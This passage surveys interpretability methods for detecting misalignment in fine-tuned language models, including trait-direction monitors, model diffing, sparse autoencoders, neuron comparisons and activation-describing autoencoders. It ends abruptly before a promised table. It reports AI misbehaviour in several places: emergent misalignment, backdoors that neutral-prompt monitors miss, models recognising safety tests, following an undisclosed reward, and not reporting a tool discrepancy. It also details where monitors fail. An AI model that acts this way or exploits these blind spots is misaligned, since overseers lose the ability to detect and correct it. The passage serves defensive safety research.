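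Screening for a fixed list of traits can still miss the one that matters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona directions to training texts that taught Qwen3.6-27B the same false facts in two ways. Each direction had perfectly separated held-out examples of its own trait, but only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets of texts for every fact. That result is hard to interpret because the prompt for one set included an instruction to state the claim without qualification, and the sycophancy reading may have reflected the compliant tone this produced. *Knowingly Wrong* also points out that no fixed list can flag a failure that nobody anticipated, which is when screening is most needed.

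### Trait-space monitoring step by step

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) apply seven directions at once to checkpoints, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They tested the method on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

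To extract a direction for each trait, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations per side, all from the last token before the model's answer. The trait direction d is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, scaled to length 1. The researchers extracted the directions only from the original model.

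To choose a layer, they steered each model with directions from several layers at the same strength, and kept one where steering changed the answers strongly without making them incoherent. A judge model compared the steered answers with ordinary ones, on a scale where all ties would give 0.5. Scores for the chosen layers ranged from 0.521 in Mistral to 0.689 in Llama. Steering with the Mistral directions therefore had little visible effect, although the same directions later worked well for detection.

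**Measuring drift.** At every tenth training step, the model processes 115 prompts about technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, with some that put pressure on it to agree. None of the prompts mentions the seven traits, and the model doesn't have to generate any answers. If h̄(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k, the reading for trait t and its shift since the start of training are:

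s(t, k) = h̄(k) · d(t)

Δs(t, k) = s(t, k) − s(t, 0)

The seven shifts together form the drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues divide it by the length of h̄(0), because typical activation lengths differed about 80-fold between models. If the average activation in the two-dimensional example moves from (4, 3) to (3, 1), the honesty reading falls from 4.8 to 2.6, a shift of −2.2. Dividing by 5, the length of the original activation, gives a scaled shift of −0.44.

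**Predicting behaviour.** Interpreting a shift of −0.44 requires knowing how models with such shifts behave. Nghiem and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four calibration datasets: insecure code, mostly harmless requests with some harmful ones that the model obeys, bad medical advice, and ordinary school maths. Three runs per dataset and 13 checkpoints per run gave them 156 labelled checkpoints for each model. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on these checkpoints to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven shifts.

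The labels came from 72 open-ended questions with one answer each. GPT-4o graded every answer for alignment from 0 to 100. After refusals, stray code and incoherent text were removed, answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm when the forest predicted a rate above 6%. If all 72 answers count, five misaligned ones are enough to make a checkpoint dangerous. With so few answers, a rate near 6% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so labels close to the threshold depend partly on chance.

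### Results on held-out datasets

The test used three datasets not used for calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. These produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 1.8%, and flagged five of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Its AUROC was 0.989.

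The table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the same kind of predictor. Nghiem and colleagues report each alternative with a predictor that performed well, except for the non-alignment concepts and random directions, where all the figures are for random forests.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
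| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main components of activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Overall size of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Seven non-alignment concepts | 36.9% | – | – |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | – | – |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona direction detected almost as many dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, it flagged 8.4% of the safe checkpoints and missed 14.7% of the dangerous ones. The non-alignment concepts, which included formality, humour and warmth, are a more informative control. Nghiem and colleagues extracted them in much the same way as the seven traits, so the advantage of the traits can't come merely from having seven numbers or from using contrastive prompts.

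Nghiem and colleagues also checked the labels with a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It regraded the answers from the final checkpoint of all 36 test runs, and every run stayed on the same side of the 6% threshold. The results of a separate test with 140 other prompts matched the monitor's on 96.4% of checkpoints.

The false positive rate is less reliable than the false negative rate because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from training on number sequences, which didn't misalign any of these models and barely moved their activations. The choice of predictor also matters. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. On the calibration data, the random forest was slightly better by one measure and gradient boosting by another, so a developer could reasonably have chosen either.

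The monitor's success doesn't show that each direction measures the trait it is named after. The honesty direction alone missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking directions together missed 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint, although those three had looked the most robust on the calibration data. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven traits as a joint coordinate system rather than reading each number as a separate measure of behaviour.

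### One dominant axis, and a test with matched answers

Nghiem and colleagues also asked whether different kinds of fine-tuning move a model in the same direction. They applied principal component analysis to the drift vectors from the end of the 48 calibration runs, and a single axis explained 78.6% of the variance. Movement along this axis consisted mostly of lower readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and a higher reading for power-seeking. The axis hardly changed when they left out any one dataset.

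Part of this dominance comes from the choice of traits, because the seven directions overlap and a shift along one tends to appear in the others. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by replacing the real drift with random drift of the same size. In 95% of trials, the main axis then explained at most 54.5% of the variance. In the full activations, which don't depend on the choice of traits, one axis explained between 37% and 78% of the drift in each model, compared with at most 24% for random drift at the same 95% level. So there is a shared direction of change, but the 78.6% figure overstates how much of the pattern is due to the models.

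Harmless training can move a model along the same axis as harmful training. In Llama and Gemma, training on school maths and training on bad medical advice moved the models in almost the same direction, by different amounts. The amount of movement doesn't reliably indicate harm either. One Llama run trained on insecure code and another trained on wrong professional advice ended at nearly the same point on the axis, but the first gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the second gave 29.2%. A monitor that used only this axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test.

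A matched experiment gave the best evidence that the full set of seven shifts reflects more than the amount of training. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset about extreme sports whose answers endorse reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then trained each model separately on the reckless answers and on the safe ones, with three runs of each kind.

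Between 7.4% and 26.4% of a model's test answers were misaligned after training on the reckless answers, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the safe ones. In Llama, training on the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as training on the reckless ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was 21% as high. In Qwen, the drift was 65% as large and the predicted rate was 39% as high.

In this experiment, the monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. Four of the misses came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints, all from runs that ended close to the 6% threshold. The low false positive rate is more convincing here than in the main test, because the safe runs did change the models' activations.

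### Timing, cost and transfer

The monitor gives little advance warning. In the 24 main-test runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The median lead was 0 steps and the mean was 0.4. Nghiem and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to give a behavioural test. All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous, so a developer who had stopped to investigate wouldn't have wasted the effort.

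The monitor saves work only if a developer fine-tunes the same model in a similar way many times, or would otherwise use a much larger test. Calibration for one model took 156 checkpoints with 72 answers each, or 11,232 answers to generate and grade. Running the same behavioural test on every checkpoint of one new run takes 936 answers, so calibration takes as much work as testing 12 new runs directly.

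Calibration also requires examples of the failure, so a developer who wants this kind of monitor must first deliberately misalign copies of the model. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test with harmful advice removed from the calibration data but the reckless sports answers kept. The monitor still did fairly well on advice, missing 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints overall, though it missed 31.7% in Qwen. When they removed the sports answers too, it missed 68.0% overall and every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Qwen and Gemma then had no dangerous calibration checkpoints. A random forest can only average the rates in its calibration data, so it could not have predicted more than 6% for either model.

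The alarm threshold is less robust than the monitors' ranking of checkpoints. When GPT-4.1 reworded the system prompts used to extract the directions, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, AUROC stayed above 0.92, but the tree-based monitors missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 under full fine-tuning, so the monitors predicted too little misalignment. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the random forest's miss rate to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the correct labels to find that value.

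Transfer to larger models was unpredictable. Monitors calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, even though a smaller Qwen was among the calibration models. A simple linear predictor missed 34.5%. After new calibration runs on the larger Qwen itself, the random forest missed 16.4%.

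Long training runs can cause false alarms because harmless drift accumulates. Over 626 steps on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, an alarm based only on the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although the models stayed below the danger threshold throughout. Nghiem and colleagues corrected this by adding a long benign dataset to the calibration data and giving the predictor the number of training steps and the drift per step. The new alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice and at most 2.8% of the Alpaca checkpoints in any model. Replacing the single axis with all seven traits made this version worse. In Llama, a linear classifier using the seven traits and the step count flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints.

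Recalibration didn't fix the monitor when the starting model was already misaligned. The drift vector measures change since the start of training, so a model that begins misaligned and stays that way has zero drift. The original monitor never raised an alarm in these runs. After recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint at low thresholds. The best balance between missed detections and false alarms came when Nghiem and colleagues raised the share of misaligned answers that counts as "dangerous" from 6% to 22%, but the monitor still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A developer would therefore need independent evidence that the starting model is aligned.

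All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, either on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment or on harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, although Wang and colleagues had shown that it can cause the same problem. The experiments also didn't cover deliberately hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. The monitor reads only the model's activations on the 115 neutral prompts, which would probably not contain the trigger.

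## The view that whole models should be compared

Trait-space monitoring works only if someone chooses the right traits before training starts. Fine-tuning may change something nobody thought to name, and the readings along the chosen directions can stay the same. Suppose the average activation in the two-dimensional example moves from (4, 3) to (8, 0). It moves by 5, which equals its original length, but the honesty reading stays at 4.8 because the move is perpendicular to the honesty direction, (0.6, 0.8).

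Larger activation spaces leave more room for changes that the measured directions miss. If activations have 4,096 numbers, seven directions leave at least 4,089 dimensions unmeasured, and a change in a random direction would have, on average, less than 0.2% of its squared length along the seven. Changes from fine-tuning aren't random, and measuring the seven traits worked well for detecting one kind of misalignment, but the experimenters had planned for that kind, so the result is little evidence about how well the method would detect unexpected changes.

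Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language when the prompt was entirely in English, according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic had not planned this change, and a list of alignment traits would be unlikely to include a direction for replying in the wrong language.

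The alternative, which researchers call model diffing, is to compare the two models as wholes and look at whatever differs. Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that let programmers approve an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million lines of code. The analogy is weaker for reading the result, because fine-tuning may change billions of weights slightly, and someone still has to work out what those changes mean.

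### Subtracting one set of weights from another

Fierro and Roger compare the weights directly. They have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as sycophancy, and then under a prompt that asks for its opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving the system prompts out of the training data. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the trait vector is:

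w = θ₊ − θ₋

Both copies also learn things unrelated to the trait, such as the usual length of the answers. The subtraction should cancel much of this, as it does in a mean difference. To monitor another fine-tuning run, they subtract the weights before training from the weights after it to get a second vector, τ, and compute the cosine similarity between w and τ. In a model with only two weights, θ₊ = (3, 5) and θ₋ = (0, 1) would give w = (3, 4). A run that moved the weights by (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one that moved them by (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

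Fierro and Roger tried this on emergent misalignment, with "evil" vectors built either from personality questions or from datasets that cause the misalignment. Apart from a few odd cases, the similarity distinguished models trained on such datasets from control models. The method doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves. That could help detect a backdoor, because the weights have changed whether or not a test prompt contains the trigger.

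Adding the same vectors to a model's weights can also steer it. In tests of sycophancy that differed more from the training examples than earlier tests had, adding a weight vector changed the content of answers, while steering with persona vectors was surprisingly weak. In another test, Fierro and Roger trained a model never to refuse maths questions, then tried to restore its refusals for harmful questions phrased as maths problems. Weight steering restored them, but activation steering with the same refusal data didn't. They compared weight steering with only one family of activation methods, so the result doesn't show which approach is better in general.

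Using this method as a detector only partly avoids the need to choose in advance what to look for, since someone still has to decide to build a vector for "evil". Fierro and Roger also doubt that a developer could do much with a single, possibly unreliable score for evilness. They expect the method to fail if a model's misbehaviour comes from reasoning it does while running rather than from a disposition that training strengthened.

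### What a model represents while reading unrelated text

Another approach needs no trait at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They record activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens and subtract. With x for a text and j for a token position:

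δ(j) = average over texts of [a_tuned(x, j) − a_original(x, j)]

This is a mean difference between two models instead of two sets of prompts. The text is the same for both models, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues interpret δ with a technique called Patchscope. They give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a pattern in which a word is followed by an arrow and the same word. They then replace the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of δ. The model tends to continue the pattern, so its most likely next words give a clue to what δ represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking, δ at the first token produced "Cake" and "Culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions also made its answers resemble the training data.

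Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had emergent misalignment, and others had learned to hide a word in a guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The researchers gave the clues to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 97% of them and reached a strong understanding for 60%. Without the clues, an agent reached only 12% and 6%, even with 50 questions. With the clues but no questions, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 94%.

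The traces may be so clear because the training was so narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed one set of false-fact documents with an equal amount of ordinary pre-training text, the agent's score fell to the lowest possible grade. Using fewer training documents also weakened the traces, but the model then learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the training subject everywhere because every example was about it. Developers usually train on broad mixtures, so an auditor shouldn't expect to do as well on a commercial model. Minder and colleagues warn against treating narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning. Their warning also applies to trait-space monitoring, whose tests used some of the same subjects.

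A readable trace of a subject isn't a sign of harm. Good and bad medical advice would both presumably leave traces of medicine, so the auditor would still have to find out which kind the model had learned.

### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder allows a finer comparison because it divides an activation into many items that researchers can examine separately. The comparison is simplest if a dictionary trained on the original model also works for the fine-tuned one. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one does on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using dictionaries of 65,536 items with 100 active at a time.

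The dictionaries transferred well. Moving from ordinary text to conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Earlier researchers had attributed such results to the two models' nearly identical activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens where the models differed most, those whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, and the dictionaries still captured much of what was specific to the chat model.

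Fine-tuning had changed which items were active. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of items active in both models by the number active in either. If each model has 100 active items and they share 30, the ratio is 30/170, or about 0.18. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning makes existing concepts active in new contexts instead of creating new ones.

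They then examined refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In the chat model, they selected the 64 items whose activity rose most from harmless to harmful requests, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the component along this approximation lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. A direction built the same way from the base model's 64 items lowered it only to about 70%. Only five items appeared in both sets. Chat training had apparently linked refusal to concepts that the base model already had but didn't use for harmful requests.

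The evidence that nothing new was created is weaker. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length, and some of the rest could be new.

Feature drift can be large even when the activations as a whole change little. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on four tasks and compared them with the original, using dictionaries trained on the original. The table gives average cosine similarities at the end of fine-tuning for layer 22 of 26, using the largest dictionary.

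| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right, as a small example shows. The activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because they share the same large first number. Without it, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder removes a constant part of the activation before encoding it and sets weak items to zero, so a small shift can switch an item on or off. The right-hand column may therefore exaggerate the change by counting items that were already close to their thresholds. Still, a monitor that scored only the similarity of raw activations would have detected very little change.

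Chopra also looked up descriptions of the items that changed and had a language model sort them into categories. Safety training affected earlier layers more than the other tasks did. Every kind of fine-tuning changed some items with no apparent connection to the task, so an auditor who reviewed every changed item would have to examine many unrelated to either the task or safety.

### Neurons as units of comparison

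Sparse autoencoders became popular because many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which made them seem too hard to interpret. In November 2026, two groups revisited whether neurons can be interpreted. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends mostly on strong neuron activity. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given short written descriptions of neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.

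A neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers should examine this vector as well as what activates the neuron. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about password-cracking software and the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

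Each neuron is in effect a steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts, and researchers can study it without training a dictionary or collecting labels. Neurons are also convenient for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared such pairs in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits learned from seemingly unrelated data. They used the differences to find neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods based on the weights. Like Galichin and colleagues, they concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pre-training.

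They also tested neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering. Neurons chosen for their connection to a kind of harm mostly detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. So a trained classifier is usually still the better detector for a known danger, and neurons are more useful when there are no labelled examples.

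Comparing neurons also exposed a weakness in "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them. A developer who saw only the model's lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Translating activations into sentences

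Words and dictionary items still leave much for a person to piece together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to describe an activation in ordinary prose. Their system, a natural language autoencoder, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to reduce:

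loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes h hard to reconstruct. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to write summaries of the text the model had just read. The summaries alone let the reconstructor explain 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

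The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two parts could have learned a private code based on the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning.

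False details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the system named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they can't check claims about what the model is "thinking" in the same way.

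Some claims of that kind have passed other tests. In one experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

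The descriptions also helped explain the replies in foreign languages. They contained references to Russian well before the model wrote any Russian, and the idea that the user was a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

Anthropic also uses the system in safety tests before it releases a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better, and it may not write that it has recognised the test. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and had a grader look for signs that the model thought it was in a test. The grader found these signs in the descriptions for many test transcripts, though the transcripts' text contained almost none. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the grader flagged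 two, both about designing tests.

In the hardest trial, an AI agent audited a deliberately misaligned model to find the root cause of the misalignment. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. The news site Noqta gives their success rates as 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

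Anthropic's interpretability team has nonetheless made it a priority to detect misalignment that models don't put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research likely to help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning (Claude Mythos 5.2 does this more than its predecessors), so reading their text may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

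### Why researchers still use named directions

The most obvious advantage of a named direction is that it takes little compute, since each reading is only a dot product. A natural language autoencoder needs a full copy of the model to write each description, and in the test-recognition experiment a grader had to read 50 descriptions per transcript. A developer could do this for a few suspicious checkpoints but might not for every tenth step of every training run.

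A named direction also gives developers one number per trait, which they can use to calibrate an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues could report a miss rate because they had defined what counted as dangerous, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of unforeseen failures. Researchers can plant hidden problems and count how many an auditor finds, as in the misalignment audit, but the success rate may depend heavily on which problems they plant.

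Comparing whole models also produces false alarms. If each of 65,536 dictionary items had a 1% chance of crossing an alarm threshold after harmless training, about 655 would do so. Monitoring seven traits with the same error rate would produce a false alarm in at most 7% of harmless training runs. Someone has to sort through the hundreds of changed items, as Wang and colleagues did when they steered a model with 1,000 candidates to find the toxic persona.

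Descriptions in plain English need interpretation too. In another part of the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which could have suggested that it planned to mislead the user. But these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and a separate analysis showed that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A dishonesty score could have raised the same suspicion with far less compute, but it wouldn't have helped researchers find the explanation.

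More elaborate tools don't always work better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested, where simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and also worked on the activation-difference study, argues for judging methods by measurable tasks connected to safety.

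A developer can also use open-ended tools to decide which directions to name. Once researchers suspected that Opus 4.6 was making inferences about the user's native language, they counted references to each language in the descriptions across five transcripts. The language of the eventual reply stood out early in all five. A concept direction could track the same thing with less compute in later training runs, but it would not have helped in the first run because nobody yet had a reason to look for it.

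## Whether concepts are directions, and whether one direction serves both uses

A developer who extracts a direction for honesty usually hopes to use it both to measure honesty and to steer the model toward it. Under the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, the same vector should work for both. Doubling the amount added should make the model more honest without changing anything else, and also adding a vector for formality should make its answers both honest and formal. Experiments from 2026 contradict each of these predictions in at least some cases, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

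### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the two properties Olah described, that scaling a direction changes a concept's intensity and that adding directions combines concepts. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction, v, that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four lengths. Adding α₁v to the activations steers the model toward only the first task, adding α₂v steers it toward only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write text with negative sentiment.

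The length of Hewitt's vector determines which behaviour the model produces, rather than how strong that behaviour is. If length set only intensity, a longer vector would give more of the same behaviour, such as gloomier text from a longer negative-sentiment vector.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steers the model towards a different task. If concepts combine by addition, the sum of the vectors should produce both behaviours. Instead, the sum steers the model towards an unrelated third task, as if adding a vector for honesty to one for formality made the model answer in French.

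One objection to these vectors is that they may not resemble anything the model computes when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which adjusted the numbers step by step to make example answers more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. Nothing in that process ensures a resemblance. A mean difference at least comes from activations the model produced on its own.

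Hewitt anticipated the objection and disagrees with it. Averages of points in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, and Wu and colleagues had found that trained vectors steer better than mean differences. Hewitt invites anyone who considers the distinction critical to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and grants that such a definition may exist.

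This answer is only partly convincing. A trained vector may steer well because it exploits the later layers in a way that ordinary text never does, so good steering is no evidence that the vector is natural. Olah's two properties describe how a model represents concepts while it processes text, and Hewitt's experiments show how a model responds to vectors that someone searched for. But training a vector is also a search, so a developer who steers with a trained vector can't assume that making it longer will strengthen the same effect.

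The weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear directions, still holds. Hewitt accepts this but objects to relying on linearity as a general fact when designing safety tools. Any intervention might have complicated effects inside the network, so Hewitt recommends strong evaluations and choosing whatever controls and monitors models best. This is close to treating directions as tools and judging them by tests.

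### Adding ordinary mean differences

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether concept vectors add, using mean differences, so the objection about trained vectors doesn't apply. The concepts came from mathematics, where definitions are exact. For example, a monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, so if concept vectors add, the vector for "monoid" should be close to a weighted sum of the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". For 14 concepts of this kind, the best weighted sum explained about 20% of the vector, while sums of randomly chosen concepts explained 12% to 17%.

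Gangloff also took 21 pairs of concepts whose definitions differ by one requirement, such as having inverses. If the word-vector arithmetic of "king" and "queen" also worked for these concepts, adding the same requirement would move the vector in roughly the same direction each time. The average cosine similarity between such moves was only 0.03 to 0.06. Both samples are small, and Olah was describing concepts that are present together in one text, which is a looser kind of combination than a definition.

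Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested the hypothesis statistically. If a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break the vector down into features that include the one for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The problem could lie in the autoencoder rather than the vectors, because Jørgensen and Hansen showed that the automatic labels on such features are often poor.

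*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Lang Gao, 2026) revises the hypothesis that concepts are directions rather than abandoning it. It tries to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on the next, as Tan and colleagues had observed. In this account, the concept still has a central axis, but success also depends on the plane perpendicular to the axis, which has sensitive and insensitive sectors. To use this account for steering, a developer would need to know which kind of sector applies to a given prompt.

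### The best filter and the best push

Even if a concept is a direction, researchers still have to choose a vector to represent it, and the best choice may depend on the use. Zou and colleagues had found that logistic regression gave the most accurate readings of utility but hardly steered at all. Comparisons of that kind take two or more fixed vectors and see which does better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead built a continuous family of vectors between a good probe and the mean difference, and tested both uses at each point:

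w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how much examples vary within the positive and negative classes. I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much Σ affects w. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w points in nearly the same direction as Δμ. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class differ widely, because readings along those directions are noisy. With enough data, λ = 0 would give the Fisher discriminant, a standard formula for the linear score that best separates two groups.

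Activation sizes vary greatly between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. This variance is about 0.01 in their Llama model and several thousand in their Gemma model.

**The side-effect budget.** A vector could seem to steer better only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured the disturbance on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. With p₀ for the model's next-token probabilities without steering and p for those with it, the side effect is:

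K = average over the sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

K is 0 if steering changes nothing on these sentences. The budget is the K that the mean difference produces when the push is 10% as long as the activation (1% in Gemma, whose activations are much longer). Every vector in the family was then compared at the strength where its K equalled this budget. This equalises disturbance only on neutral text, so two vectors with the same K might still disrupt a particular task by different amounts.

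The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The main concepts were truthfulness, tested on TruthfulQA, and sentiment, tested on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more probable the true answer was than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

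In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. With the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table shows the effect of steering with the vector at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect at the same budget.

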